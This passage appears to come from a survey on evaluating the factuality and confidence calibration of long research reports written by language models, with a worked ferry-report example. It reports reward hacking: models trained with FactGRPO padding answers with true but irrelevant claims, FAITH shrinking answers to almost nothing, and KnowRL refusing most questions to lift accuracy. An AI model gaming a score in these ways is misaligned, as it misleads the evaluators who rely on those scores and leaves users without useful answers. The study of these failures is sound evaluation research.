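No method gave a substantial gain. FAITH had the highest precision only because its answers contained almost nothing. With irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO's F1 on biographies was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's, a difference that was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO and FAITH lowered accuracy by about 18 and 25 points, respectively.

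The methods could still work despite these results. Amatya and colleagues used one fairly small model, trained it once with each method, and had less computing power than some of the original teams. FactGRPO received only about a tenth of its published training steps. The study's more robust finding is that several choices about how to evaluate the answers affected the scores more than the training did.

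Measured precision depends on whether irrelevant claims are counted. When a language model removed claims that didn't address the prompt, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for every method that wrote long answers. A human audit suggests that the model removed too many claims, so the true drops are probably smaller.

The source of evidence had an even larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points, from 35% to 14% for the untrained model. FLAME and FactGRPO, which had scored just below the untrained model, now scored above it.

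This seems to contradict *FactAlign* (2024), which introduced that method and reported that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference to its evaluation. But FactAlign's evaluator could search across Wikipedia, whereas Amatya and colleagues used only the subject's own article, and an actor's page may leave out a role that the film's page lists. When Amatya and colleagues tested FactAlign's published model with a broad Wikipedia index, it scored 3.1 points higher than the model it was trained from, close to the 2.7-point difference they found with web search. Wikipedia may therefore be adequate for comparing two models on well-covered topics, as long as the evaluator searches enough of it.

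K is usually a median, so it also depends on which other models are in the study. The median for biographies was 5 in a pool that included several versions of FAITH, which gave very short answers, and 29 for a single model scored alone. For the same answers, the untrained model's F1 was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. Adding a few models that barely answer can therefore raise the scores of all the others.

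### Raising the score without adding useful facts

A precision score counts a true statement as a success even if it doesn't address the request. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and soil. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China.

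FactGRPO's reward for factuality is S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The answer about Suarez earned 0.93, which requires at least 13 supported claims (13 / 14 = 0.93). An answer with one true claim would earn only 0.5, so the model can increase its reward by adding more true claims. FactGRPO also has a separate reward for relevance, but it was worth at most 0.1 and had no measurable benefit in a second training run. Each model that wrote long answers, including the untrained one, made true but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies.

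Repeating a claim can also raise a factuality score. In a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims.

The Eastmere report shows how much padding can achieve. Suppose someone adds seven true but useless claims, such as "ferries carry passengers".

| Version of the report | Precision | F1 with K = 7 | F1 with K = 14 |
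|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Three false claims deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Seven useless claims added | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only C1 kept | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The recall term lowers the score of the one-claim report, but it also raises the score of the padded one. With K = 14, adding trivia improves the score far more than deleting every error does, even though the padded report still gives the wrong fare.

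A model can also exploit precision in the opposite way, by making very few claims. FAITH's training cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, mainly because the method uses short answers as examples. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its answers contained no claims at all. Precision measured with VeriScore was 10.1% when Amatya and colleagues gave those answers a zero, and 78.1% when they left them out. Neither figure is much evidence of how reliable FAITH would be if it wrote a full answer.

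A model can also raise its accuracy by refusing to answer, if the evaluator ignores refusals. The accuracy of KnowRL's published model rose from 2.0% to 5.7% on 500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Before training, the model attempted 449 questions and got nine right. Afterwards, it attempted 35 and got two right.

KnowRL's reward explains why refusing is attractive. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

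2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is more than 1 only if p is above two-thirds. A model that is right 2% of the time should refuse, and users may well prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. But the rise to 5.7% doesn't mean the model knows more. Min and colleagues recommended in 2023 that evaluators report the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside precision, which would reveal both FAITH's short answers and KnowRL's refusals. Detecting padding also requires a check on relevance.

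### When the search finds nothing

A failed search doesn't show that a claim is false. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with VeriScore's search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted only 9 and left 135 unresolved. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore combines contradicted and unresolved claims into one category, "unsupported". A precision of 55% on these claims therefore doesn't mean that 45% were wrong, since the search results contradicted less than 3%.

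Some of the unresolved claims were too vague to look up. One referred to "a systematic review" on nicotine without identifying it. In other cases, the search results confirmed the parts of a claim but not the connection between them.

The score can depend on how an evaluator treats unresolved claims. Suppose a search confirms C1 to C5 and C7, contradicts C6 and C8, and finds nothing on the night sailings in C9 or the commuters in C10. Under VeriScore's rule, the Eastmere report scores 6/10, or 60%. DREAM leaves out the two unresolved claims, so it would give 6/8, or 75%. The true figure is 70%, because C9 is also correct.

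VeriScore's rule unfairly lowers the scores of reports on obscure subjects, where little evidence is online. DREAM's rule lets an agent fill a report with uncheckable claims without lowering its score. Evaluators can publish the number of unresolved claims, as with cited pages that won't open, so that readers can apply either rule.

A claim's absence from a source is sometimes evidence that the claim is false. Min and colleagues found a biography that credited the actress Julia Faye with a role in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Wikipedia's page on Faye didn't mention the film, and its page on the film didn't mention Faye, so they treated the claim as an error. That is reasonable if the pages list roles and actors fairly completely. But it wouldn't make sense to reject C9 just because a ferry company hasn't put its 2011 timetable online.

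### Disputed and changing facts

Min and colleagues assume in FActScore that people wouldn't argue about whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They therefore advise against using FActScore for debatable claims or sources that often conflict. Many datasets leave such claims out. For example, when Ning and colleagues built their Chinese dataset, they filtered out a statement about the origins of the Zhuang because scholars have more than one theory. We can't tell much from a high score on a dataset like that about how a checker would handle a controversy.

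Huang and colleagues have rules for conflicting evidence. They count a claim as supported only if no equally or more credible source contradicts it. They label it contradictory if a reliable source refutes it and nothing equally strong supports it, and inconclusive if the conflict has no clear resolution. These rules are better than counting the pages on each side, but they require the evaluator to decide which sources are more credible, and experts may disagree about that too.

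Apparent conflicts can also come from a change in the claim's scope. SciFact contains the statement that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" and labels it as supported by evidence. The study behind the label found no convincing link between common variants of the gene and breast cancer. DeepFact-Eval rejected the statement because rare variants do increase the risk. The two findings are compatible, but the statement is too broad because it covers the whole gene.

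New research can overturn a label that was once right. Another SciFact claim says that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supported it, but DeepFact-Eval marked it as unsupported, citing newer work with longer follow-up, including a 2024 study that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The older result may still stand, because it concerned serious acute events and the newer research covers a wider range of conditions. Recording the date, sources and reasons for each verdict makes it possible to revisit such cases, including C6, which was true in 2023.

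### Pages that repeat one another

Several pages that agree are strong evidence only if they reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose ten travel sites copied the €3 fare from the 2023 list, and only the ferry company's site gives the new fare. A checker that counts results would find ten pages in favour of C6 and one against. DREAM removes duplicate search results, but that wouldn't remove the ten pages if they were worded differently.

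The problem is worse when the agent and the evaluator use the same search engine. If the agent took a wrong figure from a popular page, the evaluator is likely to find the same page or a copy of it and accept the figure as confirmed. A fixed source can cause the same problem. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity's product had repeated an error from Wikipedia, which said that a film had won its director several debut awards, although a table elsewhere in the encyclopedia listed only one. The erroneous sentence cited a news article that didn't support it. The human checkers caught the error because Wikipedia contradicted itself.

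An evaluator can reduce the risk by tracing important claims to their origin, such as the company's current price list or the original study, and treating all the pages that copied from it as a single source. It also helps to look for evidence outside the page that the report cited. Both steps take extra time, so they make most sense for the claims that a report's conclusions depend on.

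## Checking whether the stated confidence is deserved

The Eastmere report states eight of its claims flatly and adds "probably" to the other two. Readers will rely more on the flat statements. An evaluator who has truth labels for the claims can check whether the flat statements are true more often than the hedged ones, and as often as their wording implies.

The evaluator gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, groups claims with similar confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true.

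### Where the confidence comes from

Confidence is easiest to check when a model states a number, such as 80%, next to each claim. Most reports express confidence only in words, so the evaluator has to choose a number for each kind of wording. In the calculations below, an unhedged statement counts as 0.95 and "probably" as 0.6.

An evaluator can also ignore the wording and ask the model the same question again. If a claim keeps turning up in the new answers, the model is presumably surer of it. Bouchard and colleagues score a claim s against m extra answers, y₁ to y_m, as

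confidence(s) = [e(y₁, s) + … + e(y_m, s)] / m

where e(y, s) is a small language model's estimate of the probability that answer y implies the claim. Suppose an agent writes five more reports on Eastmere. If four clearly give 1998 as the opening year and the fifth gives no date, C1 gets a confidence of about 0.8.

Developers who can see inside a model can also use the probabilities it assigned to the words of a claim as it wrote them, or train an extra output that predicts how reliable the claim is.

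### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If group g contains n_g of the N claims,

ECE = sum over groups of (n_g / N) × |accuracy of g − confidence of g|

| Wording | Claims | Confidence | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 | 0.95 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 2 | 0.60 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.10 |

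For the Eastmere report, ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. Both groups are overconfident.

The Brier score doesn't require grouping the claims. It is the average of (p − z)², where p is a claim's confidence and z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. A true flat claim adds only 0.0025 to the total, but a false one adds 0.9025. The total for the ten claims is 2.34, which gives a Brier score of 0.234, and the two false flat claims (C6 and C8) account for more than three-quarters of it. The report does only slightly better than giving every claim a confidence of 0.5, which would score 0.25.

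The Brier score also rewards writers for stating the confidence they actually have. A writer who believes a claim has a 60% chance of being true can expect a penalty of 0.24 for stating 60% confidence and 0.36 for stating 95%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks true claims above false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Eastmere report has seven true claims and three false ones, which makes 21 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the false claim has it in 2, and the two tie in 13. AUROC is therefore (6 + 6.5) / 21, or 0.60.

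The next table shows what happens when the numbers attached to the claims change.

| Confidence given to the ten claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat = 0.95, "probably" = 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.234 | 0.60 |
| Flat = 0.95, "probably" = 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.250 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 for every claim | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for true claims, 0.3 for false ones | 0.16 | 0.034 | 1.00 |

The second row describes the same report as the first, read by someone who thinks "probably" means 80%. ECE and the Brier score get worse, although neither the text nor the facts have changed. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on which claims rank higher. Evaluators who score hedged prose should therefore publish the number they assigned to each phrase and, ideally, the results under a second reading.

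The third row has a perfect ECE because 70% of the claims are true and each has a confidence of 0.7, but a reader can't use identical confidences to decide which claims to check. With the fourth row's confidences, the reader would know exactly which claims to check, yet that row's ECE is almost as bad as the original report's because the confidence is too low for the true claims and too high for the false ones.

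The Brier score takes both qualities into account. For the original report, it breaks down as

0.210 − 0.010 + 0.034 = 0.234

Anyone could score 0.210 by knowing only that 70% of the claims are true. The report's score improves on that by 0.010 because its flat claims are more accurate than its hedged ones, but worsens by 0.034 because it is overconfident. The loss is larger than the gain, so readers would be better off with a single warning that 30% of the claims are wrong.

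Ten claims are too few for any of this to be reliable, though. A perfectly calibrated writer who made eight claims at 0.95 and two at 0.6 would have an average ECE of about 0.11 because, for example, two claims can't be 60% true. An evaluator has to pool claims from many reports to get a meaningful ECE.

### The facts and the model's own doubts

Confidence can be "deserved" in two senses. The wording can match the facts, which is what the three scores test, or it can match the model's own uncertainty. These can differ. Suppose the agent writes five more reports on Eastmere and gives five different opening years. Its unhedged statement that the service opened in 1998 is true, but it omits uncertainty that the reader would want to know about. If all five reports instead repeat the €3 fare because the agent keeps finding the same old fare list, the unhedged wording of C6 fairly expresses the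 model's certainty, but the claim is still false.

Readers mainly care whether the stated confidence matches the facts. Developers also need to know whether it matches the model's internal confidence, because the remedies differ. If the model assigns a claim a low probability but states it firmly, its wording needs to convey that uncertainty. The model needs better evidence, not better wording, if it assigns a high probability to a false claim.

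Models' repeated answers seem to contain information about their reliability that their stated confidence leaves out. Bouchard and colleagues prompted five models for biographies, then compared each model's stated confidence in its claims with confidence calculated from repeated answers. Stated confidence was worse at separating true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69 depending on the model, against 0.72 to 0.79 for repeated answers. For GPT-4o, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.09 against 0.15) but a much lower AUROC (0.61 against 0.72), so an evaluator who looked only at ECE would have picked the less informative method.

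### Confidence scores in a research agent

Yuan and colleagues built a research agent that puts confidence scores in its reports. Its planner divides the topic into sections, and a researcher turns each section into short search questions. For each question, a specially trained model alternates between reasoning, searching and reading, and updates its confidence as it goes. A writer then assembles the report, in which many sentences are followed by a score, apparently out of 10.

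Their worked example concerns the investment principles of Duan Yongping, a Chinese businessman. After the first search, the model's confidence was 3. It then opened a page that listed three principles, and its confidence rose to 8. As printed, however, the page's text is identical to the search snippet the model had already seen, so the model had no new evidence for the increase.

Yuan and colleagues tested calibration on xBench-DeepSearch, whose questions take several searches to answer. Their model had a normalised ECE of 0.34, lower (better) than Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.36 and GPT-4o at 0.39. They call this "notably low", but if the scale is the usual one, confidence and accuracy differed by 34 percentage points on average. They give no margin of error for the 0.02 lead over Claude 4 Sonnet. They also report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the model's confidence scores help a reader tell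 right answers from wrong ones.

ECE is also a poor match for the score. Yuan and colleagues explain that the score reflects how well the evidence so far supports a conclusion and does not directly estimate the probability that the final answer is correct, but ECE treats it as that probability. If answers that score 7 are right only half the time, ECE would penalise the score even though it could be a sensible summary of the evidence. AUROC would be a fairer test because it only requires the scores to rank answers sensibly.

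Yuan and colleagues didn't test the calibration of the finished reports. They scored them with RACE, which compares report quality with a reference but doesn't check the confidence scores. Their agent got 34.13, against 48.92 for Google's. Their agent used GPT-4o to plan and write, which probably explains some of the gap, since OpenAI's own search version of GPT-4o scored only 30.74.

The other evidence on whole reports comes from case studies, and the one on investors is not reassuring. Yuan and colleagues count scores above 6 as high confidence and scores below 4 as low. Their two examples of high-confidence claims are that 63.33% of Duan's portfolio was in Apple and that Warren Buffett looks for companies with lasting advantages, such as Coca-Cola. In the report, the first scores 6 and the sentences behind the second score 5 and 3, so neither meets their threshold for high confidence.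 Charlie Munger's use of "mental models", one of the best-known facts about him, scores 3. A reader who used these scores to decide what to check would spend time on some of the safest sentences in the report.

Even if confidence were well calibrated on the short questions, it might not be for the whole report. Suppose a conclusion depends on three answers, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.8. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51%. If the answers are always right or wrong together, the chance is 80%. If no two are ever wrong at the same time, it is 40%. We can't tell from the individual scores which case applies.

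Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about multi-step agents in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Some agents also became overconfident late in a run, but averaging over all the steps hid this.

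### How well confidence separates true claims from false ones

Bouchard and colleagues made the broadest comparison of methods for individual claims. It covers the biographies and their questions on science and geography. Each of the five models answered every question once, then ten more times for comparison. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked all the claims against Wikipedia, including its own.

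The best method for each model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. At 0.80, a false claim scores higher than a true one in a fifth of true-false pairs. The simple average of e(y, s) matched or nearly matched much more complex methods, and five extra answers were nearly as good as ten. The scores worked less well as probabilities, with ECE rarely below 0.1.

One of the elaborate methods ranks claims well but produces scores that shouldn't be read as probabilities, which is almost the reverse of giving every claim 0.7. It uses PageRank, the formula Google developed to rank web pages, to find claims that are central to the whole set of answers. On GPT-4o mini's biographies it had an AUROC of 0.77 but an ECE of 0.63. The ECE is high because PageRank divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers, so every claim gets a tiny score, and the gap between confidence and accuracy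 is almost as large as the accuracy itself (65%).

Sampling takes a lot of computation for a long report, since the agent has to repeat its research several times. *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence as it writes. The training rewards scores that match the results of a fact check and penalizes confident errors most heavily. *LOVEC* also compares methods by having each one score the same existing sentences. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on WildHallu, which covers things that people have asked chatbots about, and on a set of biographies. The gap, in percentage points, is a form of ECE that allows for partly correct sentences. Ranking is the rank correlation between the scores and the sentences' accuracy, where 100 is perfect.

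| Method | WildHallu gap | WildHallu ranking | Biographies gap | Biographies ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked for a score | 6.0 | 9.1 | 24.1 | 1.2 |
| LUQ, which compares repeated answers | 21.5 | 56.8 | 29.5 | 63.8 |
| LoVeC, first training method (GRPO) | 2.5 | 57.0 | 4.2 | 64.7 |
| LoVeC, second training method (DPO) | 5.0 | 60.4 | 7.3 | 65.6 |

On WildHallu, the untrained model looks well calibrated, but its confidence scores barely distinguish accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. This is probably because it gives almost every sentence a similar high score, and most sentences in this dataset happen to be accurate. On the biographies, which contain more errors, the same scoring pattern produces a 24-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

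LoVeC's gaps are much smaller than LUQ's, but its rankings are only slightly better. LUQ's scores measure agreement between answers, so a simple rescaling might close part of its gap. LoVeC's clearest advantage is that it took about a twentieth of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that combining LoVeC's scores with LUQ's improved the ranking by about five points on average across the datasets, which suggests that a model's stated confidence and the agreement between its answers contain different information.

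In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to list its claims, each with a confidence score, before writing the answer. They found that rewarding truth and calibration together didn't work well. As the model made fewer errors, it learned that high confidence was nearly always safe, and about 95% of its scores ended up above 0.9.

Training therefore happens in separate stages. In the calibration stage, the model trains on pairs of outputs that make the same claims with different confidence, and learns to prefer the one whose confidence better matches the fact check. A later stage rewards true claims but ignores expressions of confidence, so the model can't increase its reward by sounding more confident.

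On FactBench, a collection of questions from real users, AUROC rose from 0.541 for the original Llama 3.1 8B to 0.667, and ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better calibration on biographies to uniformly low confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. That could explain its ECE but not its AUROC of 0.691, because uniform confidence would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

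The two models also wrote different claims. The original model's confidence came from word probabilities, while the trained model stated its own. The labels came from VeriScore, which treats unresolved claims as unsupported, so the trained model may have partly learned to predict what is easy to find online. It might give low confidence to a true but obscure claim such as C9.

These three studies have limited relevance to deep research reports. In most of the tests, the models answered from memory. Wrong claims made from memory are often guesses, which tend to differ from one sample to the next. But many of a research agent's errors come from its sources. If the agent reads the same outdated page every time, it will repeat the same mistake, so sampling will make it look certain.

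### Removing the doubtful claims

A system can use confidence to delete claims as well as to label them. Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-confidence half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, and accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. They also warn that the shorter text seems more confident, so readers may trust the remaining errors more. Their software keeps the original answer and the score of every claim, including the deleted ones.

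*Only Say What You Know* describes a model that does this filtering before it answers. The model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then leaves out or tones down anything from the unreliable steps. For Qwen3-14B, the average VeriScore rose from 67.5 to 73.1, and the answers became 61% shorter. When the researchers changed labels from "unreliable" to "reliable", the answers grew longer again, so the labels do affect what the model includes. But the calibration test covered only the labels on the reasoning steps, not the wording of the final answers.

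Neither method promises a particular error rate. Conformal filtering, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied to language models in 2024, does. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested it on systems that search up to three times before answering. It works as follows:

1. Score each claim by how closely it matches a retrieved document that is also relevant to the question.
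2. Take a set of practice answers and label every claim as supported or unsupported.
3. For each practice answer, find the lowest cut-off that would remove all its unsupported claims.
4. Choose a cut-off that is strict enough for the desired share of practice answers, and delete every claim below it from new answers.

With n practice answers and a permitted error rate α, the standard method sorts the n cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes number k, where

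k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Rehman and Yeh had 30 practice answers. For a 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30. The method therefore uses the strictest of the 30 cut-offs, and a single awkward answer can decide how much it deletes from all the others. These are the ranges across two models and three sets of questions:

| Target | Answers with no unsupported claims | Claims kept | Answers with anything left |
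|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 55.6–76.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 88.7–91.3% | 19.7–60.3% | 32.0–78.0% |
| 95% | 95.8–97.2% | 4.4–31.1% | 9.7–51.4% |

The method met its 95% target everywhere and exceeded or came close to its 90% target. But empty answers count as successes because they contain no unsupported claims. In the worst case, GPT-4o mini on a set of real search queries, the 95% target left only 9.7% of answers with any content, and 72% of those were fully supported. A user who assumed that each non-empty answer had a 95% chance of being fully supported would greatly overestimate its reliability.

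The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the practice ones and on the labels being right. In this study, each model labelled its own claims. The requirement that no unsupported claim survives would be even harder to meet for reports, because a report with 400 claims has many more chances to fail than a short answer.

C6 shows another weakness. This claim about the €3 ticket matches the old fare list almost word for word, so it would get one of the highest scores in the Eastmere report. If the labels were based on that list, the method would count C6 as supported. If they were based on the current fare, the method could remove C6 only by also deleting nearly everything else.

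### Letting readers make the forecasts

All the scores for hedged prose depend on someone deciding what "probably" means. To avoid this, Neil Band and colleagues proposed in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) that a text be judged by the forecasts people make after reading it. A reader gets the text and a related question, and gives a probability for each possible answer. The text is considered well calibrated if the readers' forecasts are well calibrated.

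For the Eastmere report, the question might be whether €3 is enough for a single ticket. After reading the unqualified statement in C6, a reader might put the chance at 95% and score poorly. If the report had added that the price came from a 2023 list, the reader might have said 60% and received a much smaller penalty. The evaluator doesn't have to assign a number to the phrase "according to a 2023 fare list", which is unlikely to appear in any table of hedges.

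The method also captures effects that claim-by-claim scoring misses, such as a general warning at the start of a report. It takes more work, though, because someone has to write the questions and find the readers. Band and colleagues used language models as stand-in readers during training, which takes less work but assumes that a model interprets hedges as people do. Readers' prior knowledge also affects the results, since a regular passenger would ignore the report and give the right fare. Zhang and colleagues left this approach out of their comparison because hedges in prose are hard to compare automatically.

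### Whether judges punish hedging

Better hedging may lower an agent's score if LLM judges penalize it. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). They gave judges, including GPT-4o, answers with and without phrases that express certainty or doubt. Both kinds of phrase lowered the judges' ratings, but phrases expressing doubt lowered them more.

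If judges of long reports share this bias, quality scores reward poorer calibration. If a developer deletes "probably" from C9 and C10, all ten claims have a confidence of 0.95. Only 70% are true, so ECE rises from 0.18 to 0.25 and the Brier score from 0.234 to 0.273. A judge without access to the facts might well prefer the new version because it seems clearer and more decisive. Human readers may also encourage this change, since Li and Aral found that highlighting a model's confidence lowered people's trust in its answers.

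Before relying on a judge, an evaluator can test it on three versions of the same report: one with hedges only on false claims, one with hedges on the same number of true claims, and one with no hedges. If the judge scores the first two equally far below the third, it is penalising hedges regardless of whether the doubt is justified.

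## How well the measures agree with human judges

Almost every measure described so far relies on a language model to compare a claim with evidence and give a verdict. Meta-evaluation compares those verdicts with human ones. Automatic scores often rank research agents much as people do, but they are less dependable on a single report or claim. Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, because people disagree with one another and miss errors even in their own fields.

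### Agreement, chance and rank order

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two judges give the same label. Suppose a person and an LLM each check the eight citations in the Eastmere report. The person accepts the citations for C1 to C6 and rejects those for C7 and C8. The LLM differs only on C8, accepting the citation because it treats the revenue figures as proof of a profit. They agree on seven of the eight, so raw agreement is 87.5%.

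That sounds impressive, but a model that accepted every citation without reading anything would agree with the person 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise if both judges gave out their labels at random in the same proportions:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The person accepts 6 of the 8 citations and the model accepts 7. By chance, both would accept a citation 66% of the time (0.75 × 0.875) and both would reject it 3% of the time (0.25 × 0.125), so p_e is about 69% and kappa is 0.6. For the model that accepts everything, p_e is 75% and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

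Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of item pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

### Ranking agents and judging single reports

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from their employer, the Allen Institute for AI. It consists of real questions about computer science, and its score is the average of four measures: coverage of the expected points, relevance, citation recall and citation precision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is the judge.

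Five experts read reports by six agents on 200 questions. For each question, an expert spent about 45 minutes reading three reports, then awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts did every task. The medals give 600 pairwise comparisons of reports.

The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of the comparisons, and the automatic score agreed with them on 51.6%. The score therefore did almost as well as a second expert, but agreement between the experts was itself low. Each comparison had three possible outcomes (a win for either report, or a tie). If these were equally common, chance agreement would be 33%, and kappa would be about 0.33 between experts and 0.27 between the score and the experts.

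Many of the experts' disagreements were mild. In the 55.0% figure, a comparison counts as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half-credit for those cases. That can't be right, because half-credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%. Full credit could produce the 82.9%, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners in only about 17% of comparisons.

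These are the final rankings of the six agents. The first two belong to the institute.

| Agent | Experts' ranking | Automatic ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA, small fine-tuned version | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The rankings agree on 11 of the 15 pairs and disagree on four, so tau is 11/15 − 4/15 = 0.47. The published correlation across systems is 0.40, possibly because the researchers averaged results from two sets of questions. Three of the four disagreements involve Elicit, and without it the published figure rises to 0.70. The researchers suspect that converting all the reports to one format made Elicit's harder to read. They may be right, but they left Elicit out only after seeing the results, so 0.40 is the safer figure. It is also imprecise, because swapping two neighbours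 in a ranking of six systems changes tau by 0.13.

Across single reports, the correlation was only 0.25. Single reports are harder to judge because random errors aren't averaged out. Suppose a judge prefers the better agent's report 60% of the time. Over 100 independent questions, it would favour that agent overall about 97% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all of one agent's reports, and this kind of error may have affected Elicit's.

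The same pattern appears at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation with human assessors supplied by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared human and automatic ratings of the documents that systems found for 22 research questions. The two sets of ratings ranked whole systems similarly but differed more on individual questions.

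Agreement also depends on which agents an evaluator includes. When Hwang and colleagues compared ScholarQA and Perplexity, the best and worst agents, the automatic score agreed with the experts 83.7% of the time. When they compared the two versions of ScholarQA, it agreed 43.4% of the time. The experts' agreement with each other also fell, from 73.1% to 55.3%. Agreement figures from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. RACE's published agreement with experts is 71.3%, slightly more than the experts' agreement with each other (68.4%), but that test involved only four agents.

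Overall preferences are a poor way to test a specific measure such as citation recall, which is better compared with people's ratings of the citations themselves. In a smaller study of 60 comparisons, Hwang and colleagues also had experts rate each quality separately. The automatic coverage score agreed with the experts' overall preferences 25.0% of the time and with their ratings of coverage 58.3% of the time. For citation recall, agreement rose from 43.3% to 63.3%.

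They also conclude that the judge agrees more often with experts who have a general knowledge of the topic than with experts who wrote the questions from their own research. Overall agreement was 65.0% for the first group (60 comparisons) and 57.3% for the second (75 comparisons). With so few comparisons, that gap could easily be due to chance, and the questions and one of the agents also differed between the groups.

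Agreement can be higher for measures of coverage. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had three experts rate 72 reports for breadth, depth and overall quality, and compared the average ratings with automatic scores based on which facts each report included. The rank correlations within each question were between 0.70 and 0.75. Averaging probably helped, because the average of three experts' ratings is steadier than one expert's preference. The automatic scores don't measure whether the reports are accurate.

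### Whether the source supports the claim

In their first test of the citation measures, Hwang and colleagues let experts choose which claims to check, so the experts and the judge often assessed different claims. In a second test, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported it.

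In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. If the researchers were correct, the judge wrongly accepted about 26% of all claims (0.31 × 0.85) and wrongly rejected about 5% (0.31 × 0.15), which would make its citation recall about 22 points too high. With 80 claims, the margin of error on the 69% agreement rate is about 10 points. The study doesn't report how often two researchers agreed on the same claim, so it's unclear how much better any judge could do.

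TREC has a much larger test of the same skill. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared NIST's assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. Both read each sentence alongside the first passage it cited and labelled the support as full, partial or none. These are the results for the 6,742 sentences that the assessors labelled without seeing GPT-4o's labels:

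| Support | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| None | 34.7% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o and the human assessors gave the same label 56% of the time. Based on the totals in the table, we would expect 34% agreement by chance, so kappa is about 0.33. If full support counts as 1 and partial support as 0.5, the average score is 53% according to the assessors and 64% according to GPT-4o. Yet they ranked the 45 systems similarly, with a tau above 0.79. GPT-4o could therefore identify the better systems, but it overstated how well they cited their sources.

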